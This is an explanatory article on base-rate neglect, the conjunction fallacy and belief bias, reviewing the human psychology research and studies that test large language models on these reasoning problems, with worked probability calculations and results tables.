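# Base-rate neglect, the conjunction fallacy and syllogistic errors in large language models

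## The three errors and the kinds of model tested for them

Psychologists first described base-rate neglect, the conjunction fallacy and belief bias as errors of human judgment. All three can be tested with short written problems that have a right answer, so since 2022 researchers have given the same problems to large language models, programs that produce text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. Some early models made the same mistakes as people, but many later ones do not, at least on the best-known problems. Researchers disagree about why. The later models may reason better, or their training text may have included the famous problems and their solutions.

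A well-known example of base-rate neglect comes from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974). A former neighbour describes Steve as shy, tidy and fond of detail, and the task is to judge whether he is more likely to be a librarian or a farmer. The description suggests a librarian, but there are many more farmers than librarians, and that fact (the base rate) should pull the estimate towards farmer. People who go by the description alone break Bayes' rule, the formula for combining a base rate with evidence about a single case.

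In the standard example of the conjunction fallacy, Linda is described as outspoken, bright and politically active, and the question is whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Choosing the second is a tempting mistake. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so "A and B" can never be more probable than A.

Belief bias is the tendency to judge a syllogism, an argument with two premises and a conclusion, by whether its conclusion is believable rather than whether the argument is valid. In a valid argument, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Someone shows belief bias if they accept the argument "all dogs are animals; some animals bark; therefore some dogs bark" because dogs do bark. The argument is invalid because if only seals barked, the premises would still be true but the conclusion would be false.

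### The psychology behind the tests

Belief bias comes from research on deduction. Base-rate neglect and the conjunction fallacy belong to the heuristics-and-biases programme, which Tversky and Kahneman set out in that 1974 article. They proposed that people estimate probabilities with a few mental shortcuts, or heuristics. One is representativeness, which means judging how likely Steve is to be a librarian by how closely he resembles the stereotype of one. They thought such shortcuts were generally useful, but studied the cases where they fail because the failures are systematic and so reveal the shortcut.

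To show that people had made an error, Kahneman and Tversky needed a normative standard, a rule that fixes the right answer. In one experiment they told some subjects that a personality sketch came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others that the numbers were reversed. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the sketch described an engineer should be (0.7/0.3)², or 5.44, times as high for the first pool as for the second, whatever the sketch contained. The two groups gave essentially the same probabilities. Calling this an error depends on accepting Bayes' rule as the standard.

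The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who has been part of the dispute for over thirty years, argues in *The rationality wars* (2024) that the programme applied narrow norms to problems they do not fit. "Probable", said of a single person such as Linda, can mean "plausible" in ordinary English. When experimenters ask instead how many of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers, the fallacy largely disappears. He also faults the engineer problem because the experimenters made up the sketches but told subjects they had drawn them at random. When his own group let people draw descriptions from a real urn, most of the base-rate neglect went away.

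Gigerenzer's more general complaint, which draws on Herbert Simon, is that a way of thinking can be judged only together with its surroundings, like the two blades of a pair of scissors. Probability theory gives the best answer in what the statistician Leonard Savage called small worlds, where someone knows every possible outcome in advance. People rarely know this much when they make real decisions, and a heuristic that breaks the rules of probability may then work very well. Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that this was "normative agnosticism" and that the flaw lay in people's judgments.

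Gigerenzer's objection about wording also applies to language models, since a model learns the word "probable" from people who use it loosely. His objection about experience applies even more strongly, because a model in these studies usually gets only a written description, the kind of problem that he blames for making people look irrational. But many of the newer test items state every number and ask for a calculation, so they fall within a small world, where even Gigerenzer accepts the standard.

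### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning-tuned models

Results differ so much between types of model that a general claim about "language models" is of little use. A base model has learned only to predict text, so it continues the Linda problem in whatever way its training text makes likely. Developers make an instruction-tuned model by training a base model further to follow requests, often with human raters who rank its answers. An instruction-tuned model replies to the question without a separate thinking phase. A reasoning-tuned model has had more training still, usually by reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers, and it writes out a long thinking phase before it replies.

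A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. These steps help because the model predicts each token from all the preceding text, so it can use a partial calculation in the next step. Reasoning-tuned models are trained to produce these steps. Instruction-tuned models also produce them, either because the prompt asks for them or without being asked, so experiments that measure the effect of reasoning have to control for this.

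Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, paired each reasoning-tuned model with a close relative that does not think first. DeepSeek-R1 was paired with DeepSeek-V3, for instance, and GPT-5.1 with itself with thinking switched off. He also counted the reasoning tokens each model used. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 used 620 on average and GPT-5.1 only 118. DeepSeek-R1, with a limit of 1,024, exceeded it in 79% of calls. Studies that report only the limit can therefore be badly wrong about how much thinking took place.

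There are reasons to expect human errors in all three types. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) collects the proposed causes. Training text contains the mistakes of the people who wrote it, and human raters may reward answers that share their own biases. The architecture adds other effects, mostly related to the order in which information arrives.

### How a model takes a psychological test

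Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) use a typical procedure in *Behavioral Economics of AI*. Their prompt contains general instructions, a fixed format for the reply, and the question as psychologists originally put it to people. The format requires the model to give its choice, a confidence score and a short explanation, and to label its own reasoning as intuitive or analytical. They sent each question to each model 100 times and treated every call as a separate participant.

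Repeating a prompt is useful because the replies can differ. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token it might write next, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature makes the probabilities more or less even. At zero, the model in effect always takes the most likely token, so the answer hardly varies. At higher settings, less likely answers come up more often. Bini and colleagues used 0.5, while Kraishan used 1.0 and took ten samples for each version of each question. Both settings are acceptable, but 100 replies from one model to one question measure that model's consistency on that question and can't replace testing it on 100 different questions.

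Kraishan ended the prompts with an instruction to give the number of an option, and scored the replies with a program that picked out that number. The program failed most often on Qwen3-Instruct, which gave a raw quantity, such as a percentage, in 7.2% of its replies. Kraishan discarded those replies. Another precaution is to ask every question in two versions, with and without the feature that is supposed to cause the bias. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define bias as the difference between the two replies.

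The most important decision in scoring is whether to separate human-like errors from other errors, because an error rate alone is poor evidence of a human-like bias. Bini and colleagues sort answers into rational, human-like and other. A weak model can fail the Linda problem through confusion, with no stereotype involved. In *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, published in June 2024, most wrong answers were of this sort. GPT-3.5 made the typical human mistake more often than any other model tested, but in only 21.7% of its responses.

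### The first results, and the errors that vanished

*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2023) made such tests popular. Binz and Schulz gave OpenAI's GPT-3 twelve classic problems at temperature zero. Where a problem had only two options, one correct and one popular with people, they added a third that was neither, to distinguish human-like mistakes from random ones. GPT-3 answered six problems correctly and made mistakes common among people on the other six.

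It chose the feminist bank teller. On the cab problem, a numerical test of base-rate neglect, it gave roughly the right answer, which most people do not. And it failed all three questions of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of sums with a tempting wrong answer. (A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents; most people's first thought is ten.)

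Binz and Schulz themselves doubted these results because the problems were probably in GPT-3's training data. Small changes to the problems supported their doubts. The cab problem states that 85% of a city's cabs are green and 15% are blue, but when they asked for the probability that the cab in the accident was black, GPT-3 answered 20%. The name "Davinci" alone also does not show which type of model gave these answers, because OpenAI used it for both a base model and further-trained versions.

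The idea that the errors had vanished came from a larger study later that year. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, tested ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, and 455 people. To keep models from reciting known answers they wrote 150 new versions of the Cognitive Reflection Test questions. They added 50 semantic illusions, questions with a false assumption tucked inside, such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. (It was Noah.)

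| Tested by Hagendorff and colleagues, published October 2023 | Reflection test: correct | Reflection test: intuitive error | Semantic illusions: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 18% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 74% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 88% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 26% |

The smallest models hardly ever gave the intuitive wrong answer, because they could not follow the question. As models grew, the human error appeared and rose to between 70% and 90% of answers in the largest GPT-3 models, then fell sharply. The rise also occurred outside OpenAI's models. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023), an earlier draft of the study, reports intuitive errors on 56% of items for the open model BLOOM and 63% for Meta's LLaMA.

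Chain of thought explains part of the collapse in intuitive errors. The ChatGPT models wrote out their working in most replies, and GPT-3-davinci-003 did not. When Hagendorff and colleagues told davinci-003 to use algebra, its intuitive errors fell from 80% to 29%, but correct answers rose only from 5% to 28% because mistakes in the algebra offset more than half of the gain. Chain of thought doesn't explain the whole collapse, because ChatGPT-4 still got 88% right when forbidden to show any working, and ChatGPT-3.5 did about as well as before.

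So something else had changed between the models, and it is unlikely to have been instruction tuning as such. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) point out in a preprint of the study, *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, that davinci-003 had already been trained with human feedback and that OpenAI built ChatGPT-3.5 from it. They suggest that the cause may have been better feedback training or exposure to many similar puzzles. Their data make the second suggestion hard to dismiss, since davinci-003 went from 2% to 92% on one type of question after two worked examples. All 50 questions of that type share a pattern, so a model that had never seen the new wording could still have recalled the trick. The semantic illusions have no common trick, so the improvement on them is better evidence of a general change.

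These results don't bear directly on the three errors, because the Cognitive Reflection Test requires arithmetic and checking one's first answer, and contains no base rates, conjunctions or syllogisms. The abilities are only loosely related, as GPT-3 failed every reflection question but came close on the cab problem. The test has also become too easy to separate recent models. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), a model called Jev answered nine such questions, six of them classics, correctly in all 500 attempts at each. Yet in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026), eight models averaged 0.96 accuracy on standard probability exercises and 0.59 on counterintuitive ones.

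Bini and colleagues ran a more relevant test, with ten questions about beliefs, including one on base rates. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the ten correctly, the later but small Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. The errors seem to disappear here too, but the questions were the psychologists' originals, decades old and often reprinted, so we cannot tell from the scores whether the models reasoned better or remembered more.

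### Which generations the studies cover

As of December 2026, the strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Published research on reasoning errors covers much older models, and even recent papers may not test recent ones.

| Study | Date | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Binz and Schulz | preprint June 2022 | GPT-3 |
| Hagendorff and colleagues | October 2023 | GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4 |
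| Bini and colleagues | draft of January 2026 | GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, Claude 2 and 3, Gemini 1.0 and 1.5, Llama 2 and 3 |
| Huang and colleagues | April 2026 | GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B |
| Kraishan | October 2026 | Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and V3, Qwen3 |

The delay arose because Bini and colleagues chose their model families when they began work in 2023, and Huang and colleagues needed open models whose internal activity they could record. Kraishan's panel is the most recent in the table, but the six biases he tested, including anchoring and framing, do not include any of the three errors. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), for example, reports results on the Linda problem for two newer open models, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4 31B, but it tests models as stand-ins for human respondents, so a human-like mistake may count as success.

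## The conjunction fallacy and probabilities that do not fit together

By the conjunction rule, two things together are never more probable than either one alone. In symbols, P(A and B) ≤ P(A) and P(A and B) ≤ P(B). To prove it, divide the cases in which A is true into those where B is also true and those where B is false. No case falls into both groups, and between them they cover all of A, so

P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

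A probability is never negative, so P(A) is at least as large as P(A and B). The two are equal only if A never happens without B.

The rule holds whatever we know about a person, because it applies within any group, including the people who fit a description. Suppose 1,000 women fit Linda's description and 20 of them are bank tellers. Even if 19 of the 20 are feminists, a woman picked at random from the 1,000 has a 2% chance of being a bank teller and a 1.9% chance of being a feminist bank teller.

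### The Linda problem and its disputed reading

Tversky and Kahneman published the Linda problem in 1983 in a long and a short version. In the long version, subjects rank eight statements about Linda by probability. Most are fillers, such as "Linda is a psychiatric social worker" and "Linda sells insurance", and scattered among them are the statements that she is a bank teller and that she is a feminist bank teller. The short version has only those two. The usual figure for the error is that 85% of Tversky and Kahneman's subjects thought the feminist bank teller more probable (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018, *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases*). Among students who knew some statistics, accuracy was 15% on the long version and 64% on the short one, according to *Analyzing Large language models chatbots* (Peruchini and Teixeira, 2024).

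The usual explanation is representativeness, which means that people judge probability by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller. Another possibility is that people average the two probabilities. Someone who thinks Linda is 90% likely to be a feminist and 4% likely to be a bank teller might answer 47% for both together, when the right answer can't exceed 4%. In one experiment that Kliegr and colleagues describe, simple averaging accounted for about half of the variance in people's judgments of conjunctions.

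Both explanations assume that people understood the question as the experimenters meant it. Critics doubt this, partly because "probable" can mean "plausible", as Gigerenzer points out. "And" is also ambiguous. It can refer to two groups combined, as in "he invited friends and colleagues", or only to their overlap. When Hertwig and colleagues asked people to shade a diagram of the feminist bank tellers, about a quarter shaded everyone who was either a bank teller or a feminist, a reading that makes the popular answer correct.

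The third doubt is that people may read "Linda is a bank teller" as meaning that she is a bank teller and *not* a feminist, because the other option mentions feminism and speakers usually mention what is relevant. The conjunction rule does not rank "A and B" against "A and not B". Of the 20 bank tellers above, 19 are feminists, so someone who reads the options this way should choose the feminist bank teller.

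Those who think the fallacy is real reply that clearer wording reduces it without removing it. "And" loses its ambiguity when it joins two full sentences, such as "IBM stock will rise tomorrow and Disney stock will fall tomorrow". Later experimenters designed other tasks to rule out the alternative readings, and Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) point out in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* that the fallacy persisted. In one study, paying subjects for the right answer cut the error rate from 58% to 33%. A third of the paid subjects therefore still got it wrong, even if, as critics could say, payment simply made them work harder to guess what the experimenter meant. The disputed readings probably account for part of the famous 85%, but a smaller error remains.

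Language models may share these readings, so the form of the question matters. When a model chooses between two statements, they appear side by side, which encourages the "not a feminist" reading but also makes the trap easy to recognise. Having the model give each statement its own probability, which the experimenter then compares, avoids most of the ambiguity, but an error of one percentage point can count as a fallacy.

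### Choosing between two statements

GPT-3 chose the feminist bank teller in the Linda problem in 2022. *Do large language models show decision heuristics similar to humans?* (Suri, Slater and colleagues, 2024) found conjunction errors, anchoring and framing effects in its successor, GPT-3.5, according to the summary in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*. These results are now historical. In April 2024, Peruchini and Teixeira gave the short Linda problem to the free version of ChatGPT-3.5, which answered correctly in 98.5% of 68 attempts, but in only 42.6% on a disguised version about a student called Mary.

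*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* reports tests that researchers at Bocconi University ran between 30 September and 5 October 2026 on Jev, a commercial model that returns choices and probabilities instead of text. They used two versions of the conjunction problem, the original and an edited one with the same structure. Each asks whether a person is more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. The researchers put each version to Jev 500 times, half with the options in one order and half in the other.

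Jev answered the original correctly all 500 times and the edited version incorrectly all 500 times. It was also confident in its answers. On the original, it gave the correct option an average probability of 93.6% when that option came first and 86.5% when it came second. On the edited version, those averages were 2.9% and 2.2%.

TypeSafe, the company behind Jev, trains it so that answers with a stated probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*. This goal applies to large groups of answers, so a single question can't show that TypeSafe has missed it. But a program that acts automatically on any answer above 90% would usually have acted on the wrong answer here.

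Jev's answers hardly vary when it gets the same request again, so the comparison in effect rests on two questions. The researchers therefore wrote 30 more scenarios that differed in subject, language, wording, grammatical quality and the plausibility of the added detail. They again gave Jev each one 500 times, and it chose the conjunction in 54% of the 15,000 responses.

That is close to chance, but Jev was not guessing. It answered eleven scenarios correctly every time, nine incorrectly every time, and the other ten inconsistently. Something in the wording of each scenario determined the result, but the wordings differed in too many ways for the experiment to show which features mattered. Bad grammar may explain some of the failures, for example.

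The order of the options explains part of the variation. Jev's accuracy averaged 39.8% when the conjunction came first and 52.3% when it came second, and in two scenarios changing the order took it from 0% to 100%. Order does not affect which option is more probable, so Jev is failing to apply the conjunction rule. Order does not seem to affect Jev on every task. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Sparrenberg and Sifa, 2026) tested it on 37 public datasets and found that rotating the options on a general-knowledge test did not change its accuracy.

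### What kind of model Jev is

A program sends Jev a description of a situation and one or more questions with fixed answers. Jev can select an option, place something on an ordered scale, or give the probability that a statement is true. It writes nothing, so it has no chain of thought. It is neither a base model nor an instruction-tuned or reasoning-tuned one. TypeSafe's founder, Diogo Almeida, calls it a "System One" model, after the psychologists' name for fast, intuitive thinking. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) reports response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds and describes a new architecture and training method.

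Nobody outside TypeSafe can check much of this, because the company has not published Jev's architecture or training data and says only that it is "neither small nor an LLM". *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reviews 28 papers that appeared within nine days of Jev's release and compares Jev with an older technique. Researchers have long classified text by giving a language model a question with lettered options and reading off the probability of each letter as the next token. Several open imitations of Jev do this with small Qwen models. In the reviewed papers, the new format had no accuracy advantage of its own over the old technique.

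The closest chat-model equivalent of Jev would therefore be an instruction-tuned model that has to answer at once. Even that comparison is loose, because the most probable first token sometimes differs from the answer the model would go on to write. The result carries over even less well to a reasoning-tuned model, which can write "every member of the second group is also in the first" before answering. In June 2026, Avena and colleagues found that chat models' accuracy dropped by over 20% when well-known probability problems were disguised. The direction is the same, but this evidence doesn't justify expecting a chat model to fall from 500 right answers to none. The Jev study does establish that a current commercial model can answer the original item perfectly, with high confidence, yet fail to apply the rule behind it.

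### Giving each statement a number

Imannezhad and colleagues instead asked GPT-5 for numbers. They borrowed their task from a study by Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues, who had surveyed Americans shortly before the 2020 presidential election. Participants estimated the chance that Biden or Trump would win a given state, that two such results would both happen, that at least one of them would, and that one would happen given the other. Each person gave 78 estimates from 0 to 100 about one of two sets of three states.

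In November 2025 the researchers put the same 78 questions to the August 2025 version of GPT-5. They ran the model once for each of 553 participants from the original study and collected 43,134 estimates. The questions include no personality sketch, and the single events come before the combinations, so there is little reason to read "Biden wins Ohio" as "Biden wins Ohio and loses Michigan".

The scoring formula adds up the amounts by which a conjunction exceeds each of its parts:

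score = max(P(A and B) − P(A), 0) + max(P(A and B) − P(B), 0).

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.7, B a probability of 0.3, and both together 0.4. The conjunction is below P(A), so the first term is zero. It is 0.1 above P(B), so the score is 0.1. This is a single fallacy, because the conjunction exceeds only one of its parts. A conjunction probability of 0.8 would exceed both parts, which is a double fallacy with a score of 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6.

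The conjunction rule does not catch every incoherent answer. If a model assigns a 90% probability to A, 90% to B and 50% to both happening, it obeys the rule but still contradicts itself. Each event has a 10% chance of not happening, so the chance that at least one doesn't happen is at most 20%, and the chance that both happen must be at least 80%.

The table gives the results for the matched people and GPT-5. A disjunction is a statement that at least one of two things will happen, and judging it less probable than one of its parts is a fallacy.

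| Election estimates | People, 2020 | GPT-5, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions with a fallacy | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Double fallacies, as a share of these | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| Disjunctions with a fallacy | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Average error in the sum for the two candidates in one state (should be 1) | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Average error in the sum for the four outcomes in two states (should be 1) | 1.250 | 0.00108 |

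GPT-5 broke the conjunction rule about a third as often as people did. The difference was much greater for double fallacies, which people committed in more than a fifth of all conjunctions and GPT-5 in about one in a thousand.

The 18.8% may overstate GPT-5's incoherence, since any excess counts, however small. Election results in neighbouring states tend to be correlated. If Biden would almost never win Ohio without also winning Michigan, his chance of winning both is nearly his chance of winning Ohio, and an estimate for both that is one point too high counts as a fallacy. The rate did vary strongly with the set of states.

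#### Personas, intuitive answers and a short memory

The researchers tried to put GPT-5 in the position of a human participant. Each run began with a persona that matched a real person's age, sex, education and home state. GPT-5 then received the original instructions to give intuitive first impressions and to ignore the election's outcome when answering. Its context for each answer included only the opening message and the seven most recent questions and answers.

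Imannezhad and colleagues argue that these conditions make their conclusion cautious, because a model that commits fewer fallacies than people even when told to behave like a person should do at least as well without that instruction. This argument is persuasive for the personas, since age, sex and education had no clear effect on GPT-5's error rate.

Models can imitate human errors when the problem is famous. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, six models answered the Linda problem in place of human respondents. All six gave the feminist bank teller a higher average rating than the bank teller, as people did, and four showed a wider gap than people did. GPT-5 had no such well-known human answers to copy in the election task.

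The request for intuitive answers is harder to interpret. GPT-5 is reasoning-tuned, and the researchers left its reasoning effort at the default, medium. Asking such a model for a first impression may change what it writes, but it does not turn off the thinking phase. The 18.8% therefore does not measure how GPT-5 would do if it had to answer immediately.

The seven-item memory matters most, and it affected the tests differently. Each person or run began with a block of six questions about single events. When GPT-5 estimated the second candidate's chance in a state, it could still see its figure for the first and could simply subtract that from 100. Its near-perfect sums for the two candidates are therefore weak evidence of coherent beliefs, although people also answered both questions in the same block and their sums were still off by a quarter.

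The memory limit had the opposite effect on conjunctions. For most of the 72 later questions, GPT-5 no longer had access to its single-event answers, yet its probabilities had to be consistent with them. The researchers did not vary the memory length, so the size of either effect is unknown.

GPT-5's training data also included the 2020 results, but the model doesn't appear to have repeated them, since it gave Trump the better chance in Georgia, which Biden won. The researchers then ran 100 of the personas on a hypothetical 2028 election between an unnamed Democrat and an unnamed Republican. The conjunction fallacy rate fell to 12.9%, so recall of the outcome can't be what kept the rate low.

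#### Why the errors are nearly all single

Imannezhad and colleagues compare GPT-5's errors with a psychological model that uses the mathematics of quantum theory. In that model, a person judges the likelier event first and then judges the second event in light of the first. The judged probability of both events is the first event's probability multiplied by a number no greater than 1, so it can exceed the probability of the less likely event but never that of the likelier one. The model therefore allows single fallacies but not double ones, which matches GPT-5's answers.

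This is a resemblance, and other explanations also fit. An average always lies between the two numbers averaged, so a model that partly averaged would also commit only single fallacies. A nearly coherent model whose estimates were occasionally a few points too high would do the same, provided that its estimates for the two parts were far apart. GPT-5's average estimates for Trump and Biden in Missouri differed by 82 points.

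The sizes of GPT-5's conjunction and disjunction fallacies were almost perfectly correlated across runs (0.97, against 0.03 for people), which the researchers also take as a sign of one underlying mechanism. The arithmetic of probability could produce the same pattern. By the addition rule, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). In the worked example this gives 0.7 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.6, which is 0.1 below P(A), while the conjunction is 0.1 above P(B). If a model's estimates follow the addition rule, a conjunction fallacy therefore produces a disjunction fallacy of exactly the same size. The researchers also warn that the correlation may be an artefact of how few errors GPT-5 made.

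### Wider tests of coherence

A set of probabilities is coherent if it satisfies the conjunction rule and all the other rules of probability. Coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate, as when a forecaster gives rain a 10% chance and dry weather a 90% chance in a place where it rains every day. Researchers can therefore test a model's coherence by checking its replies against one another, even on questions whose answers nobody knows.

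#### The law of total probability

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models, released more recently than GPT-5, on the law of total probability. The law allows someone to work out the chance of an event by going through the possible circumstances one at a time:

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X given z),

where the sum runs over every possible circumstance z. Suppose a model thinks a news source 60% likely to be careful. It gives a claim a 90% chance of being true if the source is careful and 50% if it is careless. Its overall figure should be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. If the model answers 0.80 when asked directly, its judgments contradict one another.

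Potash's prompts contained short records, such as the past accuracy of a source or the inspection log of a faulty machine, from which the model had to infer a hidden circumstance. He asked for each probability in a separate conversation so that no model could see its other answers, which is a stricter setup than the one used for GPT-5. He then compared the model's direct answer with the one calculated from the component probabilities, and measured the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

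| Model, tested by Potash (October 2026) | Average gap in log-odds | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 1,100 |

The two best models were off by less than two percentage points on average. All seven models were nearly coherent on the artificial problems, which stated every number and required a calculation. The large gaps appeared mostly when the evidence was given in words such as "usually", or when the event was a conjunction of several linked claims. On problems with both features, the average gap was 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

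On the linked claims, Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than its answers about the parts implied, which is the direction of the conjunction fallacy. Gemini's direct answers tended to be lower. Language models therefore do not all tend to overrate conjunctions, even when their probabilities are clearly incoherent.

Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate unstable answers from persistent contradictions. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have the same average gap, but GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, while more of Gemini's persisted, so averaging several answers would help GLM much more. In all seven models, answers with larger gaps were further from the truth, so a user who doesn't know the right answer could use the gap as a warning.

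Longer reasoning was not associated with better coherence. The two most coherent models used the fewest reasoning tokens, and DeepSeek V4-Pro used over forty times as many as GPT-6.1 Sol but had a larger gap. Comparisons between models are weak evidence, because these seven differ in many other ways and did not all run at the same effort setting. Potash's comparison within each model is better evidence. When a model reasoned longer about one wording of a question than about another, its gap was no smaller on average. But he only observed these differences in length, so we can't infer from them what would happen if reasoning were switched off.

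#### Statements and their negations

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested Jev and the open model Qwen3.8-27B on simpler requirements in September 2026, with Qwen's thinking phase disabled. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applied. For example, the labels for a pair of sentences could be that one follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. For each label, they asked in separate requests whether it applied and whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 1.

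Jev was off by 0.064 on average, about five times what the small random variation in its answers would produce. Its answers leaned too far toward yes, and its probabilities for the three labels, when it was asked about each separately, added up to 1.14 instead of 1. Human judgments show a similar pattern, with probabilities that add up to roughly 1 for a statement and its opposite but to more than 1 for three or more possibilities.

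When the researchers read off the probability that Qwen's next token would be "yes", Qwen missed by 0.293, and in 196 of 480 pairs it rejected both a statement and its negation. When they asked Qwen to write down a probability, it missed by 0.122. An incoherence score therefore depends on the method of questioning as well as the model. Jev did better than Qwen here by either method, but it often broke the conjunction rule a few days later, so coherence about negation evidently doesn't guarantee coherence about conjunction.

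#### Inference with "probably"

People express uncertainty in words more often than in numbers, and the rules of probability also apply to words like "probable". The conjunction rule implies that if Ann and Bob will probably both come to a party, then Ann will probably come. But if Ann will probably come and Bob will probably come, it does not follow that both probably will. If each has a 60% chance of coming and they decide independently, the chance that both come is 36%.

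Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, built 14,320 yes-or-no questions from these two patterns and eleven others, and gave them to 29 models. Each model's score was the lower of its accuracy on questions where "yes" is correct and its accuracy on questions where "no" is correct, so a model that always says "yes" gets zero. Only 9 of the 29 models did better than chance.

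Most of the failures came from a fixed preference for one answer, whatever the inference. Accuracy also differed by up to 64 percentage points between equivalent questions, such as whether a conclusion is "not valid" and whether it is "invalid". A model with a strong bias toward answering "yes" may still have learned how "probably" works, so the low scores are better evidence of unreliable answers than of a specific misunderstanding of probability.

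Hasan and colleagues think their results conflict with the idea that GPT-5 has a consistent internal model of probability, since Imannezhad and colleagues asked for numbers in only one format. The objection about format is fair, but Hasan and colleagues did not test GPT-5. Most of their 29 models were open, and the closest to GPT-5 was GPT-5.4-mini, so GPT-5 might have passed this test too.

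## Base-rate neglect in numerical problems and in stereotype problems

The conjunction rule limits the probabilities that someone can consistently hold at one time. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a probability should change when evidence arrives, such as a positive medical test or a description of someone's character. It follows from two ways of writing the probability that a hypothesis H is true and that evidence E also turns up:

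P(H and E) = P(H) × P(E given H) = P(E) × P(H given E).

Dividing by P(E) gives the rule:

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / P(E).

P(H) is the prior, the probability of H before considering the evidence, and in the problems below it comes from a base rate. P(H given E) is the posterior, the probability of H after considering the evidence.

### The screening problem

Suppose that 1% of the women who attend routine screening have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of women with cancer (its sensitivity) and for 9.6% of women without it (its false-positive rate). By the law of total probability, the overall chance of a positive result is 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.096 = 0.103. A woman who tests positive therefore has a 0.008 / 0.103, or 7.8%, chance of having cancer.

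The calculation is easier with natural frequencies, which are counts of people. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. About 95 of the other 990 also test positive. So about 103 women test positive, and 8 of them have cancer. This doesn't require a formula because the counts already include the base rate.

A third version uses odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

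The likelihood ratio is P(E given H) divided by P(E given not H). Here it is 0.8 / 0.096 = 8.3, so a positive result is 8.3 times as likely with cancer as without. This raises the odds of cancer from 1:99 to 8.3:99, which is again a probability of 7.8%.

We can also use the odds version to measure neglect, by raising the prior odds to a power w before multiplying. The base rate gets the full weight that Bayes' rule requires if w is 1 and no weight if w is 0, in which case the answer to the screening problem becomes 89%. Shavit (2026) points out in *Two base rates, two weights* that psychologists nearly always describe base-rate neglect with a single number of this kind.

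### How people answer

Many people who try the screening problem, including physicians, give the sensitivity as their answer, according to *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025). An answer of 80% may come from confusing the chance of a positive test given cancer with the chance of cancer given a positive test. Psychologists call this the inverse fallacy, and it is not quite the same as ignoring the base rate.

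Such problems are easier when the numbers are given as counts (natural frequencies) rather than probabilities. In a study described by Araya (2025), in *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases*, fourth- to sixth-graders could not solve them with probabilities, but with natural frequencies the sixth-graders did as well as adults did with probabilities. Even with counts, accuracy is below 40% on problems with one count nested inside another, according to Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*.

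In the taxi-cab problem, a cab is involved in an accident at night in a city where 85% of the cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time in tests says the cab was blue. The probability that it was blue is 0.15 × 0.8 / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2), or 41%, but people often answer 80%. Li and Rui (2024), in *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, give human accuracy as under 35%.

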